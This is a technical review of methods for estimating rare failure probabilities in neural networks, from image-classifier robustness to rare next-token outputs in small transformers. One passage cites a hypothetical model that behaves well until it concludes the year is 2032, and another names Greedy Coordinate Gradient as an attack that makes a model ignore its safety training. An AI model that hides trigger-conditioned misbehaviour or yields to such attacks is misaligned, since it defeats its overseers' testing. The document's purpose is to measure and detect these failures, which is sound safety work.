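In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) brought multilevel splitting to neural networks, using it to estimate how likely a small random change to an image is to change the label that a classifier gives it. Most earlier work either searched for a small change that would alter the label, using adversarial attacks, or tried to prove that none existed, using formal verification. But finding one such change doesn't show how common they are, and complete proofs did not scale to the networks used in practice.

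Their input distribution is simple. Each pixel value of the original image shifts independently by a uniformly random amount between −ε and ε, so the perturbed images fill a small box around the original. For MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, the box has 784 dimensions. The score uses the network's logits, the numbers it gives each class before turning them into probabilities. If c is the label of the original image and zᵢ(x) is the logit of class i for a perturbed image x, the score is

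g(x) = max zᵢ(x) − z_c(x), with the maximum over all i other than c.

The score is negative as long as the label stays the same, and the rare event is a score of at least 0. If the network gives the right digit a logit of 12 and the highest logit among the wrong digits is 5, the score is 5 − 12 = −7.

The algorithm is subset simulation with two changes, and each level is set so that 10% of the images pass it. Standard subset simulation runs one chain from each image that reached the level and keeps every state, but this algorithm draws N copies at random from those images and applies M random-walk moves to each. It also stops and returns zero if the running estimate of the probability falls below a cut-off P_min.

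The cut-off is necessary because the true probability may be exactly zero. In that case the highest score in the box is below 0, and the levels would rise towards it without the run ever ending. The running estimate can only fall, so if a run stopped at P_min had continued, its final estimate would have been even lower. In one experiment Webb and colleagues set P_min to e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, so a run could pass more than a hundred levels before stopping.

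If the proposal is symmetric, moves inside the box need no density test, because all perturbed images are equally probable. Webb and colleagues adapted the step size separately for each particle, halving it when fewer than 23.4% of the particle's moves were accepted and raising it by 2% when more were. To limit the build-up of correlation, they also moved every particle at each level, including the one copy of each survivor that an ordinary last-particle algorithm would leave in place.

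### Agreement with direct sampling and formal verification

The first test used a network small enough for formal verification, with six inputs, that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. The data set comes with 500 properties, and earlier formal analysis had shown that 172 can be violated and 328 cannot. With 10,000 particles and 1,000 moves per level, splitting found violations of all 172 and estimated a violation probability of zero for the other 328. Direct sampling with 10¹⁰ samples missed eight of the rarest violations. The two methods agreed closely where direct sampling was accurate.

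A splitting run took about three seconds, and a direct run of 10¹⁰ samples took about three minutes. This comparison overstates splitting's advantage for the more common violations, which direct sampling could have measured with far fewer samples. Splitting with these settings uses ten million evaluations at each level after the first. Even with ideal moves, it would beat direct sampling with the same budget only for probabilities below about 5 × 10⁻⁶.

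In theory, with ideal moves, keeping half the particles at each level gives a smaller variance than keeping a tenth. But in their experiments, Webb and colleagues found that keeping more particles biased the estimates for rarer events, especially when they made fewer moves per level, so they kept a tenth as a compromise between bias and variance.

They then tested image classifiers on ten images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs. Both networks had two hidden layers of 256 units. When ε was large enough to make failures fairly common, the splitting estimates matched those from direct sampling with five billion samples. MNIST needed about 250 moves per level for acceptable accuracy and 1,000 for high accuracy. CIFAR-10, which has about four times as many inputs, needed more. Splitting also agreed with direct sampling on a larger network with about two million parameters,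 trained on CIFAR-100, although only 300 particles fitted in memory at once. For this network, each direct estimate used five million samples and took about an hour, while splitting took 5 to 15 minutes.

These comparisons cover only probabilities large enough to estimate by direct sampling. At smaller values of ε, the evidence for the estimates is that they fell along a smooth curve and stabilized as the number of moves increased.

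A last experiment followed an MNIST network while it was trained to resist perturbations of up to ε = 0.1. Splitting was also used to measure the failure probability at larger sizes, which the training did not target. The probability fell for ε = 0.2, but for ε = 0.3 it began to rise again after about 20 rounds of training. The training method also produces certificates that prove no perturbation in the box changes the label. The share of images with a certificate is a lower bound on the share that are robust, because the proof can fail for a robust image. The share for which splitting returns zero is an upper bound, because a robust image has no failures to find. Computing the certificates took too much memory for ε = 0.2 and 0.3, and for ε = 0.1 during the early rounds.

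### A hypothesis test with two particles

Many users only need to know whether the failure probability p is below some limit. *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) turns the last-particle algorithm into a test for this. The user chooses a critical probability p_c and an error rate α, and the algorithm replaces the lowest-scoring particle up to m times. If all the particles have changed label before it reaches that limit, the test rejects the network and gives an estimate of p. Otherwise, it certifies the network for that image.

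The limit m follows from the Poisson law for the number of replacements. For N = 2 and p_c = 10⁻¹⁰, an ideal run on a network with exactly the critical probability needs 46 replacements on average. It needs 64 or more only about 1% of the time, so m = 64 gives α = 1%. Any network with a higher failure probability is less likely to pass. The limit grows only with the logarithm of 1/p_c, reaching 167 for p_c = 10⁻³⁰.

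With only two particles, the test takes little compute but is imprecise. At m = 64, a network has an even chance of passing only when its failure probability is about 10⁻¹⁴, which is 10,000 times lower than the user asked for. With 20 particles, m rises to 512 and a network has an even chance of passing at about 10⁻¹¹. This strictness is often acceptable in a safety test. The estimate of p from a rejected network is much less useful, because with two particles it is typically off by a factor of about 60 at p = 10⁻¹⁵.

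The error rate α also assumes ideal moves. Tit and colleagues prove that the distribution of the levels converges to the ideal one exponentially fast as the number of moves grows, under a condition on the proposal. This result is asymptotic, and their experiments used 20 or 40 moves per replacement. Too few moves can leave copies tied with their parents. Replacements then add to the count without raising the level, so the run reaches m too early and the test certifies a network that should fail. With two particles, each copy's parent is the only other particle, so all variety comes from the moves.

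Results on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, show that such errors may matter. Tit and colleagues compared their test with a complete formal verifier on 225 combinations of network and property. The test certified all 107 cases that the verifier proved safe. But with p_c set at 10⁻⁵⁰, it also certified 9 of the 112 cases that the verifier found unsafe. Ten repeated runs gave the same decisions.

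Tit and colleagues attribute the nine errors to p_c being too high, which would mean that the true failure probabilities are below 10⁻⁵⁰. This seems unlikely in most cases. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, and if these are uniform, a failure region of that probability would have an average width of 10⁻¹⁰ of the allowed range in each dimension, which is finer than single-precision numbers can resolve. Slow mixing or a missed region seems at least as plausible, and either could occur without the runs disagreeing.

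Tit and colleagues estimate that the test takes four orders of magnitude less computation than the earlier method at typical settings, which moves about a thousand particles a thousand times each at every level. With two particles and 50 moves per replacement, the test needs about 230 evaluations for each factor of ten in p, while the earlier method needs about a million. Part of this saving comes from answering an easier question. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the test took about 1,000 to 1,500 evaluations per image for p_c = 10⁻¹⁵. It certified 81% of 100 test images for the network ResNet50 at ε = 0.02 and 59% at ε = 0.06.

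For uniform noise, Tit and colleagues drew a standard normal number u for each pixel and shifted the pixel by ε(2Φ(u) − 1), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This shift is uniform between −ε and ε. They could then apply the Gaussian-preserving move to u, which keeps the shift uniform without special treatment at −ε and ε.

### Smooth levels and gradients

All these methods treat the network as a black box and use only its score. Backpropagation, the procedure used in training, also gives the gradient of the score, which shows how to change each pixel to raise the score fastest. Tit and colleagues count one gradient as about the same amount of computation as two evaluations of the network.

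Hard levels make this information difficult to use. The conditional distribution above a level is simply the original distribution with part of it cut off, so its density doesn't reflect whether a particle is getting closer to failure. The alternative is to replace the levels with a gradual tilt,

π_β(x) ∝ π(x) × e^(−β max(0, −g(x))),

where π is the original distribution. When β = 0, this is π itself. As β increases, the distribution favors images with scores closer to 0, and in the limit only failures remain. The total weight of the tilted density falls from 1 to p along the way. The ratio of the total weights at β and a larger value β′ is the average of e^(−(β′ − β) max(0, −g(x))) over particles from π_β, and the product of these ratios is the estimate of p. Each particle therefore contributes a fraction between 0 and 1 at each stage, where ordinary splitting counts it as either above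 the level or below it.

The tilted density has a useful gradient, which allows Hamiltonian Monte Carlo moves. The algorithm gives a particle a random velocity and simulates its motion for a few steps, while the gradient pushes it towards higher density. It then accepts or rejects the end point to correct for errors in the simulated motion. The single-step version is called the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm.

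*Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2023) compared these moves with the 2018 method on an MNIST image whose failure probability was about 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶. The gradient-based estimates were close to this value with about five moves per stage. The 2018 method's estimates were far too low with 20 to 200 moves, and it needed at least 500 to reach the right value on average. For ResNet18 on an ImageNet photograph with a failure probability of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, the 2018 method estimated the probability as zero even with many moves and particles.

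These results call for some caution because the reference values come from very long runs of the gradient-based method itself. Direct sampling would need about 10¹⁰ evaluations for the ImageNet case and about 4 × 10¹⁷ for the MNIST case. Most runs of the 2018 method also used fewer than the 1,000 moves that Webb and colleagues recommended for MNIST. However, the 2018 method's MNIST estimates approached the reference value as the number of moves increased, which supports both the reference value and the explanation that the older moves mix slowly. A variant with smooth tilting but no gradients also gave low or widely scattered estimates, so most of the improvement seems to come from the gradients.

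### Rockets and driving systems

Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, had already combined the same smooth tilt with Hamiltonian moves to test complete control systems. Their random input describes the environment, such as wind gusts or the shape of a race track, and a simulation of the whole system produces the score.

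They added bridge sampling, which estimates the ratio between two neighboring distributions using particles from both and works well if the distributions overlap. To increase the overlap, they also trained a neural network called a normalizing flow at each stage. It learns an invertible change of coordinates that makes the particles look like a standard Gaussian. Training the flow needs few extra simulations because it uses particles the algorithm already has.

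They gave each method the same number of simulations, between 50,000 and 100,000, and ran it ten times. The table shows the root-mean-square error as a percentage of the true probability. For the two racing systems, it includes only the variation between runs, because even the reference values were uncertain:

| System | Failure probability | Direct sampling | Adaptive splitting | Smooth tilt with gradients | Smooth tilt with gradients and flows |
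|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 49% | 74% | 62% | 31% |
| Rocket 1 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 105% | 18% | 11% | 10% |
| Rocket 2 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 29% | 12% | 18% | 9% |
| Racing system A | about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 104% | 101% | 95% | 48% |
| Racing system B | about 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 98% | 90% | 89% | 35% |

Ordinary splitting did well on the rockets, even though the input was a 100-dimensional sequence of wind gusts. It did worse than direct sampling on the mountain car, which has only two inputs, because the failure region is thin and strongly curved and the particles have trouble moving along it. The shape of the failure region therefore mattered more than the number of inputs. Gradients alone helped little on the mountain car or the racing systems. The racing simulator could not supply gradients, so they came from a statistical approximation of the score.

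The mountain car also shows how narrow a formal guarantee can be. A neural network controls a car that must build up enough speed to climb a hill. Other researchers had proved that the controller succeeds from every starting position in a given range if the car starts at rest. When Sinha and colleagues gave the car a tiny random starting speed, which the proof did not cover, the controller failed about once in 60,000 attempts.

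The two racing systems had almost the same average reward, 903 and 899, but the one with the slightly higher average was about 2.6 times as likely to get a very low reward. Direct sampling with the same budget could not distinguish the two systems.

### Importance sampling from the most likely failures

Importance sampling can also use the structure of the network. With Gaussian inputs, it is natural to sample around the most probable failing input, but one such point is often not enough. A plane through that point, perpendicular to the line from the mean when the inputs are standard normal, divides the space in two, and failures on the same side as the mean can receive enormous weights. The method therefore finds the most probable of these failures, draws another plane through it, and repeats until every failure lies beyond at least one plane. The points found this way are called dominating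 points, and the proposal is a mixture of Gaussians centered on them.

*Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives a method for finding all the dominating points of a network built from rectified linear units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network is linear within each of many regions, so the search for the next point can be written as a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The resulting estimator is provably asymptotically optimal as the failure threshold rises, a stronger guarantee than splitting has with imperfect moves. However, the search ends only when the solver has proved that no failures remain on the near side of all the planes, a formal verification problem that becomes very hard for large networks.

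Missing one of the points can make the estimate far too low. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) prove this in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* for a single standard normal input X that fails if X ≥ γ or X ≤ −kγ, when the proposal is a normal distribution centered on γ alone. With γ = 5 and k = 0.8, failure means X ≥ 5 or X ≤ −4, and 99% of the failure probability lies on the negative side. A sample from the proposal falls below −4 with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁹, so no practical run will contain such a sample. The run accurately estimates the probability that X ≥ 5, with a small and stable error bar, but this is about 110 times lower than the true failure probability.

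Arief and colleagues warn that splitting can go wrong in a similar way when the particles miss a region. They instead train a classifier whose predicted failure region is guaranteed to contain every real failure, then estimate the probability of that region, which gives an upper bound on p. The guarantee requires failures to be monotone, meaning that raising any input of a failing case cannot make it safe. This may be reasonable for some driving scenarios, but it doesn't hold for image pixels.

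### A small probability is not a proof

A positive estimate from splitting proves that failures exist, because the run has found at least one. An estimate of zero does not rule them out, since their probability may be below the cut-off or the particles may have missed them.

A network can also look robust to random noise but fragile under deliberate attack. Suppose that the score near an MNIST image is roughly linear and that shifting any one of the 784 pixels by ε changes it by one unit. An attacker who shifts every pixel by ε in the worst direction changes the score by 784 units, while uniform random noise changes it with a standard deviation of only √(784/3), or about 16. If a change of 157 units changes the label, the attacker needs only a fifth of the allowed perturbation. Random noise would have to change the score by 9.7 standard deviations, which has a probability of about 10⁻²².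 Webb and colleagues say that their measure may be the wrong one when there is an effective adversary. It suits failures that arise by chance, such as those from sensor noise.

Tests can certify far more images than proofs can. For MNIST images with ε = 0.1, the incomplete verifier DeepPoly proved that 22% were robust, while the two-particle test certified 85% with p_c = 10⁻³⁵. The true share of images with no failures is probably between these figures, but neither method determines where. *PROVEN* (2018) converts the bounds used in formal verification into guaranteed bounds on the probability that the label changes. Its certificates improved on a worst-case method by up to about 75% when it required the label to stay the same under at least 99.99% of random perturbations. This requirement allows a failure probability of up to 10⁻⁴, far higher than the 10⁻¹⁵ or less in the splitting experiments.

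### Why the transfer was fairly easy

The original theory needed little change to apply to image classifiers. The tester chooses the noise, so its distribution is known exactly and is easy to sample. The noise is also continuous, so a particle can move a small amount in any direction, which is not possible with text. The logits vary continuously with the pixels, so a score computed from them rises gradually before the label changes and almost never produces ties. Gradients are available, and simple formulas turn normal random numbers into the required noise. Checking whether the label has changed needs no human judgment.

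The main weakness is that each estimated probability applies only to one image, one noise size and an unrealistic type of noise. Independent uniform noise on every pixel is convenient, but real disturbances such as fog, blur or a dirty lens affect many pixels together. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) addresses part of this problem by estimating risk conservatively when the distribution of perturbations is unknown. Zhao's survey *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) discusses the difficulty of turning results for a single model into claims about the safety of a whole system.

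Some recent research has turned from estimating these probabilities to reducing them. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared training methods using 229 models and seven data sets. In most cases, training against deliberate attacks reduced failures under random noise more than methods designed for random noise did, but those methods kept higher accuracy on unperturbed images.

*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) replaces the usual score in subset simulation with one learned from examples of failures and non-failures. In a test on 100 MNIST images, direct sampling with a million samples per image gave an average failure probability of 0.0040. The learned scores reproduced this almost exactly, while a standard version of subset simulation gave 0.0096. Wang and colleagues attribute the overestimate to a badly set threshold, so it is not evidence that the difference between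 logits is a poor score. These failures are also not rare by the standards of the earlier work. Direct sampling can measure a probability of 0.004 to within about 10% with 25,000 evaluations, and it needs no training examples. The result shows that a learned score can work when failures are common enough to learn from, but not whether one can guide particles to failures that nobody has seen.

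## Rare next tokens in small transformers: estimates of zero and estimates too high

Text cannot change by small amounts as an image can, because replacing one token with another can alter the whole input. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, built a benchmark for rare-event estimation on text inputs. They used small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, so that they could measure the true probabilities by brute force and compare each method's estimates with them.

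The model reads a random sequence of tokens and computes a logit for each of the 48,262 tokens that could come next. It always outputs the token with the largest logit, so the only randomness is in the input. For a target token t, the task is to estimate

p = P(z_t(x) > zᵢ(x) for every other token i),

where zᵢ(x) is the logit of token i for input x. Wu and Hilton used models with one, two and four layers, whose activations are vectors of 512 numbers. They drew the inputs from eight distributions. One produces hexadecimal characters, another produces pieces of Python code that end in a colon, and a third produces "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by capital letters and punctuation. In every distribution the tokens at different positions are independent, so the inputs look like word salad even when all the tokens are English.

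To get reference probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran 2³² random inputs (about 4.3 billion) and counted how often each token ranked first. They then chose 256 target tokens for each combination of model and distribution, with reference probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could use about 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs of the model. With that many runs, direct sampling has a 48% chance of seeing the target token at least once if its probability is 10⁻⁵, but only about one chance in 15,000 if it is 10⁻⁹.

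The reference values are themselves direct-sampling estimates. Parulekar and Liu calculate that a token with p = 10⁻⁹ has 4.29 expected hits among the 2³² inputs, which gives a relative standard deviation of 48%. This falls to 15% at 10⁻⁸ and about 5% at 10⁻⁷. The selection of targets adds a smaller problem. A token needs at least five hits to count as having a probability above 10⁻⁹. A token whose true probability is 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ gets that many about 7% of the time, and its reference value is then more than double the true one. Among the rarest targets, a perfect method's estimates would therefore look slightly too low on average.

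The setting is artificial in other ways too. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* points out that anyone worried about a particular token could block it with a filter, and that worrying behaviors usually take many tokens. The center, where Wu and Hilton did this work, is interested in such probabilities mainly because a change in the inputs can make a rare behavior common. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton imagines a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers might never write a document that convinces it. They could instead randomize the details they are unsure of, such as the name of the president, and estimate the probability that the model misbehaves on a document drawn from the resulting distribution.

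### Searching for inputs that trigger the token

Two of Wu and Hilton's methods use importance sampling with proposals that favor the target token. The simpler one, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS), keeps the positions independent and changes only how likely each token is at each position. If π is the original distribution and q the proposal, it works as follows:

1. Start with q equal to π, and draw inputs from q.
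2. For each input, compute the gradient of the target's logit. This gives a linear estimate of how much the logit would change if any one token were replaced by any other.
3. Average these estimates over the inputs to get a score sᵢ(v) for each token v at each position i.
4. Set the new proposal at each position to qᵢ(v) ∝ πᵢ(v) × e^(sᵢ(v)/T), where T is a constant called the temperature, and keep updating the scores as more inputs come in.
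5. Give each input that triggers the target the weight π(x)/q(x), give every other input zero, and average.

Suppose the model outputs the target only when three specific tokens appear at three specific positions, each with a probability of 1/1,000, so p = 10⁻⁹. If each token raises the logit separately, the gradient will show this. With sᵢ(v)/T = 7 for these tokens and 0 for all others, the probability of each rises from 0.001 to 0.52, and 14% of the sampled inputs trigger the target. Each hit has a weight of about 7 × 10⁻⁹. With 65,536 inputs, the relative standard deviation of the estimate is about 1%. Direct sampling with the same number of inputs would almost certainly have produced no hits.

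This works because the contributions add up. If the logit is high only when the last two tokens are the same, no token is better than any other when we average over inputs, and ITGIS has nothing to favor. The second method, Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS), allows for such interactions by using the logit of the whole input:

q(x) ∝ π(x) × e^(z_t(x)/T).

This is a tilt of the original distribution, much like the one that Tit and colleagues used for images. Nobody can sample from it directly, so MHIS runs a Markov chain:

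1. Start from an ordinary input.
2. Pick a random position, and compute the gradient of the target's logit there.
3. Propose a new token for that position, favoring tokens that the gradient predicts will raise the logit.
4. Accept or reject the change by the Metropolis–Hastings rule, which corrects for the bias in the proposals so that the chain settles into q.
5. Repeat, and give each visited input that triggers the target the weight Z × e^(−z_t(x)/T).

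Here Z is the average of e^(z_t(x)/T) over ordinary inputs, which also has to be estimated. The proposals are based on Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an attack that searches for a prompt that makes a model ignore its safety training. The attack needs only one such prompt, whereas MHIS needs a representative sample from its target distribution.

The temperature T controls how strongly both methods favor the target. If T is too high, q is almost the same as π and hits remain rare. Hilton explains that if T is too low, the samples concentrate on a tiny subset of the triggering inputs, and the others receive enormous weights the few times they are sampled.

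### Why the search returns zero

ITGIS is unbiased if the proposal is fixed, and MHIS is unbiased if the chain samples from q and Z is known. But unbiasedness doesn't help much if the search never finds a triggering input, because every term in the average is then zero. Parulekar and Liu plotted the estimates against the reference values and found that both methods frequently returned zero for the rarest tokens.

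The three-token example produces the same result if we change it so that the logit rises only when all three tokens are present. The gradients at ordinary inputs then give no useful direction, so q stays close to π. ITGIS becomes nearly equivalent to direct sampling, and about 99.993% of runs return zero. MHIS also struggles because it changes one token at a time, and the first two correct tokens don't raise the logit, so it doesn't favor keeping them.

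The choice of score may make this worse. Both methods use the target's own logit as the score, but the event requires that logit to be the largest. A change that raises the logit of a rare word may raise the logit of a common synonym even more. Using the difference between the two logits, as Webb and colleagues did for images, would account for this.

MHIS also aims for a single tilted distribution from the start, whereas splitting and the gradual tilts in the previous section move a population through a series of easier intermediate targets. The Alignment Research Center says that more advanced samplers, such as twisted sequential Monte Carlo, might have done better, but that it didn't try them because it was more interested in methods that avoid the search.

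Later work has made the search faster but has not solved this problem. In *Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs*, Cao, Betancourt and colleagues add a quick gradient-based test to MHIS that discards poor proposals before the model evaluates them. On the one-layer model, this reduced the running time by 16.4% with similar accuracy. On GPT-2, a larger model, the estimates from both versions were far from the reference values. Cao and colleagues suspect that the chain rarely visits the rare region within 65,536 model calls, which makes the estimates too low. If so, this reduction in running time would do little to improve them.

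In some cases no search can work. The Alignment Research Center's example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code designed so that nobody can find an input that produces a given code. Splitting would also fail here, because getting a nearly correct code doesn't help us work out how to change the input. But the probability of any particular code is easy to estimate. If we treat the output as random, it is about 2⁻²⁵⁶.

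### Recombining activations

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) doesn't need to find a triggering input. It uses the activation just before the model's final step, in which a fixed matrix turns 512 numbers into the logits, and it estimates how often ordinary pieces of activations would trigger the target if they were combined differently:

1. Run n ordinary inputs through the model and record their activations.
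2. Whiten the activations, which means subtracting the mean and changing coordinates so that each coordinate has variance 1 and no two coordinates are correlated.
3. Find the shortest whitened vector that gives the target the largest logit. If the activations were Gaussian, this would be the most probable activation that triggers the target.
4. Split each activation into a part a, which lies along the direction of that vector, and a part b, which is perpendicular to it.
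5. Combine the a from every input with the b from every input. The estimate is the fraction of these n² combinations that give the target the largest logit.

With n = 65,536 there are 4.3 billion combinations, as many as the inputs behind the reference values. The logits are linear in the activation, so for a given b, the values of a that trigger the target form an interval. After sorting the values of a once, the computer can quickly count how many fall in each interval without checking every combination. Parulekar and Liu report that an estimate for the two-layer model takes about 1.3 seconds once the activations are available, compared with 72 seconds for ITGIS and 132 for MHIS.

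Hilton says the method grew out of attempts to model the logits as Gaussian. The Gaussian fitted the bulk of the distribution but not the tails, and most of the benefit turned out to come from cutting the activations into two pieces.

QLD works best when the values of a and b needed to trigger the target are about equally rare. For example, if p = 10⁻⁹ and the required values each have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁵, we expect about two of each among 65,536 inputs. Recombining them gives about four successes out of 4.3 billion pairs, even though no single input had both. If the required a instead has a probability of 10⁻⁷ and the required b has a probability of 10⁻², more than 99% of runs contain no suitable a, and the estimate is zero. QLD uses the direction of the shortest triggering vector, which is meant to avoid this imbalance.

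### Uncorrelated but not independent

Recombination assumes that a and b are independent, but whitening only makes them uncorrelated, which is a much weaker condition. Suppose a equals 1 with probability 1/1,000, −1 with probability 1/1,000, and 0 otherwise, and b has the same distribution. They could represent two unusual features of a text that almost never occur together. Suppose also that each of the four combinations in which both are nonzero has probability 10⁻⁹. The products ab = 1 and ab = −1 are then equally likely, so the correlation is zero. If the target occurs exactly when a = b = 1, its true probability is 10⁻⁹. QLD pairs each a with every b, including those from other inputs, so its estimate averages 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 10⁻⁶. This is a thousand times too high, and taking more samples does not remove the error.

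QLD can also give estimates that are too low. If a and b are always nonzero together and their signs are independent, they are still uncorrelated, but the true probability of a = b = 1 is 1/2,000. QLD would again give 10⁻⁶, which is 500 times too low. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the model and the inputs. On this benchmark QLD mostly overestimated, and Parulekar and Liu found that the overestimates were largest for the rarest tokens. Errors from selecting the targets can't explain the overestimates, because those errors would make the estimates look too low.

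Parulekar and Liu connect the bias to the distribution of the activations. In many transformers, a few coordinates take values far larger than the rest. Whitening equalizes the coordinates' variances but doesn't remove their heavy tails or make them independent.

### How to score an estimate

Whether zeros are worse than overestimates depends on the scoring rule. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss. For a true probability p and an estimate p̂, it is

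p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1.

The loss is 0 for a perfect estimate and depends only on the ratio of the estimate to the true probability, so a tenfold error counts the same at 10⁻⁵ as at 10⁻⁹. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 10 − 2.3 − 1 = 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of 0.1 + 2.3 − 1 = 1.4. The loss is also a proper scoring rule, so someone who is unsure of p minimizes their expected loss by reporting their average belief. But a single estimate of exactly zero has an infinite loss, which makes the average over all tokens infinite.

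To avoid this, Wu and Hilton adjusted every estimate x before scoring it, replacing it by

ax^c + b.

They chose a, b and c separately for each method, model and distribution to minimize the loss, leaving out the token being scored. This turns a zero into b, a positive number chosen using the true probabilities of the other tokens. A method can therefore score well despite returning zeros, if it returns them for tokens with similar probabilities. Suppose a method returns zero only for tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸, and that these are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The best single value for all of them is 3.9 × 10⁻⁹, and its average loss is 0.21, much less than the loss from a tenfold overestimate.

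The adjustment also removes any constant bias. If every estimate is ten times too high, setting a to 0.1 corrects them all. The 2024 scores therefore mainly measure how well a method distinguishes rarer tokens from less rare ones. That is useful to know, but Parulekar and Liu object that nobody could make this adjustment in practice, because it requires the probabilities that the method is supposed to estimate.

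Their alternative, the shifted-power loss, stays finite at zero without adjusting the estimates. It is

p^(α−2) × ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt,

with the integral running from p to p̂. The integral adds up the distance from the truth, giving more weight to errors at small values of t. The parameter α sets how much worse it is to be too low than too high, and the factor in front keeps the loss roughly independent of the size of p. The floor ε is a very small number that keeps the weight finite at t = 0. Without it, α = 2 gives exactly the Itakura–Saito loss, α = 0 gives a rescaled squared error, and α = 1.5 treats both directions equally. These are the losses when ε is negligible:

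| α | 10 times too low | 10 times too high | 100 times too low | 100 times too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 1.4 | 94 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 40.5 | 0.4 | 4,900 | 0.5 |

Parulekar and Liu suggest α = 1.5 for comparing methods and values from 3 to 6 for auditing catastrophic risks. An optional extra parameter gives more weight to the rarest events, but their reference values are also the noisiest.

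The loss from an estimate of zero depends heavily on the floor, ε. With α = 1.5 and the value Parulekar and Liu used, ε = 3.5 × 10⁻¹², the loss is 30 when the true probability is 10⁻⁹ and about 3,400 when it is 10⁻⁵. With α = 2 and ε = 3.3 × 10⁻¹³, these losses rise to about 3,000 and 30 million. A few zeros for the less rare tokens can therefore dominate the average. When Parulekar and Liu varied ε over four orders of magnitude, the losses of ITGIS and MHIS fell steeply as ε grew, so the exact size of a loss dominated by zeros means little.

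QLD can still give estimates of zero. For the two-layer model on hexadecimal characters, its average loss with α = 2 was about 14,600. Overestimates can't produce a loss this large, because even an estimate 100,000 times too high has a loss of only 10.5. A single estimate of zero among the 256 targets, for a token with a probability of about 10⁻⁶, would be enough.

### How the 2024 ranking changed

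Wu and Hilton found that, under their own scoring, both search methods (ITGIS and MHIS) beat QLD on average. QLD beat a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's logit and the largest one. That method was barely better than giving every token the same well-chosen constant, although results varied a good deal between input distributions. ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones. The Alignment Research Center attributes this to larger models being less linear and having more interactions between tokens.

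Parulekar and Liu's results reverse the order of QLD and the search methods. With α = 1.5 and no adjustment, the average losses on the four-layer model were 47 for QLD, 380 for MHIS and 707 for ITGIS. The comparison between the two search methods still agrees with the earlier study, since ITGIS had about half the loss of MHIS on the one-layer model. Parulekar and Liu also tested a splitting method, which usually did better than QLD with α = 1.5 but worse with α = 2.

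Parulekar and Liu also found a fault in the public QLD code that searches for the shortest triggering vector. A vector triggers the target if it satisfies a set of inequalities, one for each competing token. The code was supposed to tolerate negligible violations, but a mistake in the comparison made it count vectors that only just satisfied an inequality as violating it. The shortest triggering vector always lies on the boundary of the triggering region, where the target ties with another token, so the fault affected exactly the vectors the code was meant to find.

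Correcting the code improved QLD's results, so the 2024 study had understated QLD's performance. We can't tell from the published averages how much of the reversal comes from the corrected code and how much from the new scoring. The two studies also measure different things. The search methods may still be better at ranking tokens by rarity when true values are available for calibration, but frequent zeros are a serious weakness for someone who has only the raw estimates.

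### Estimates without samples for random networks

Treating activations as nearly independent works much better in networks with random weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, study multilayer perceptrons, which alternate between multiplying by a weight matrix and applying a fixed function to each number. The weights are random but known, the inputs are standard normal, and the aim is to estimate the average output of that particular network. If the last function gives 1 when its input exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise, this average is the probability of exceeding the threshold.

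Their method runs no inputs through the network. It describes the activations at each layer by their cumulants, a series of numbers that begins with the means and covariances. All cumulants beyond the second order are zero for a Gaussian, so the higher ones measure how far the activations depart from one. The calculation goes through the network one layer at a time:

1. Start with the cumulants of the input, which are known exactly.
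2. At each matrix multiplication, transform the cumulants with the weights. This step has an exact formula.
3. At each nonlinear function, expand the function in a series of polynomials suited to the normal distribution, and use the first terms to approximate the new cumulants.
4. Keep only cumulants up to a chosen order K, and read off the mean at the last layer.

For a fixed depth, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ as the width n grows. Wu and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently small errors, the best version needs about 1/n as much computation as direct sampling for the same accuracy. Their proof covers polynomial functions, and they confirm the predicted scaling experimentally for the rectified linear units used in real networks.

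The small-probability tests used 205 random networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, and K = 3. The method used about as much computation as direct sampling with 5,695 inputs. That many samples can't reliably detect events much rarer than 1 in 5,695, or 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. At probabilities 100 times smaller, the method's relative error was still under 30%. Direct sampling would need more than six million inputs to be as accurate, about 1,100 times as many. The method outperformed every alternative tested until the probability fell to around 2 × 10⁻⁸, nearly 10,000 times below the sampling limit.

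There is a mathematical reason to expect weak dependence with this method, unlike with QLD. In a wide random network of width n, the correlation between two different units is typically about 1/√n, or 6% for a width of 256, and the method tracks it. But errors accumulate with depth. With eight hidden layers at this width, including fourth-order cumulants made the method less efficient than direct sampling.

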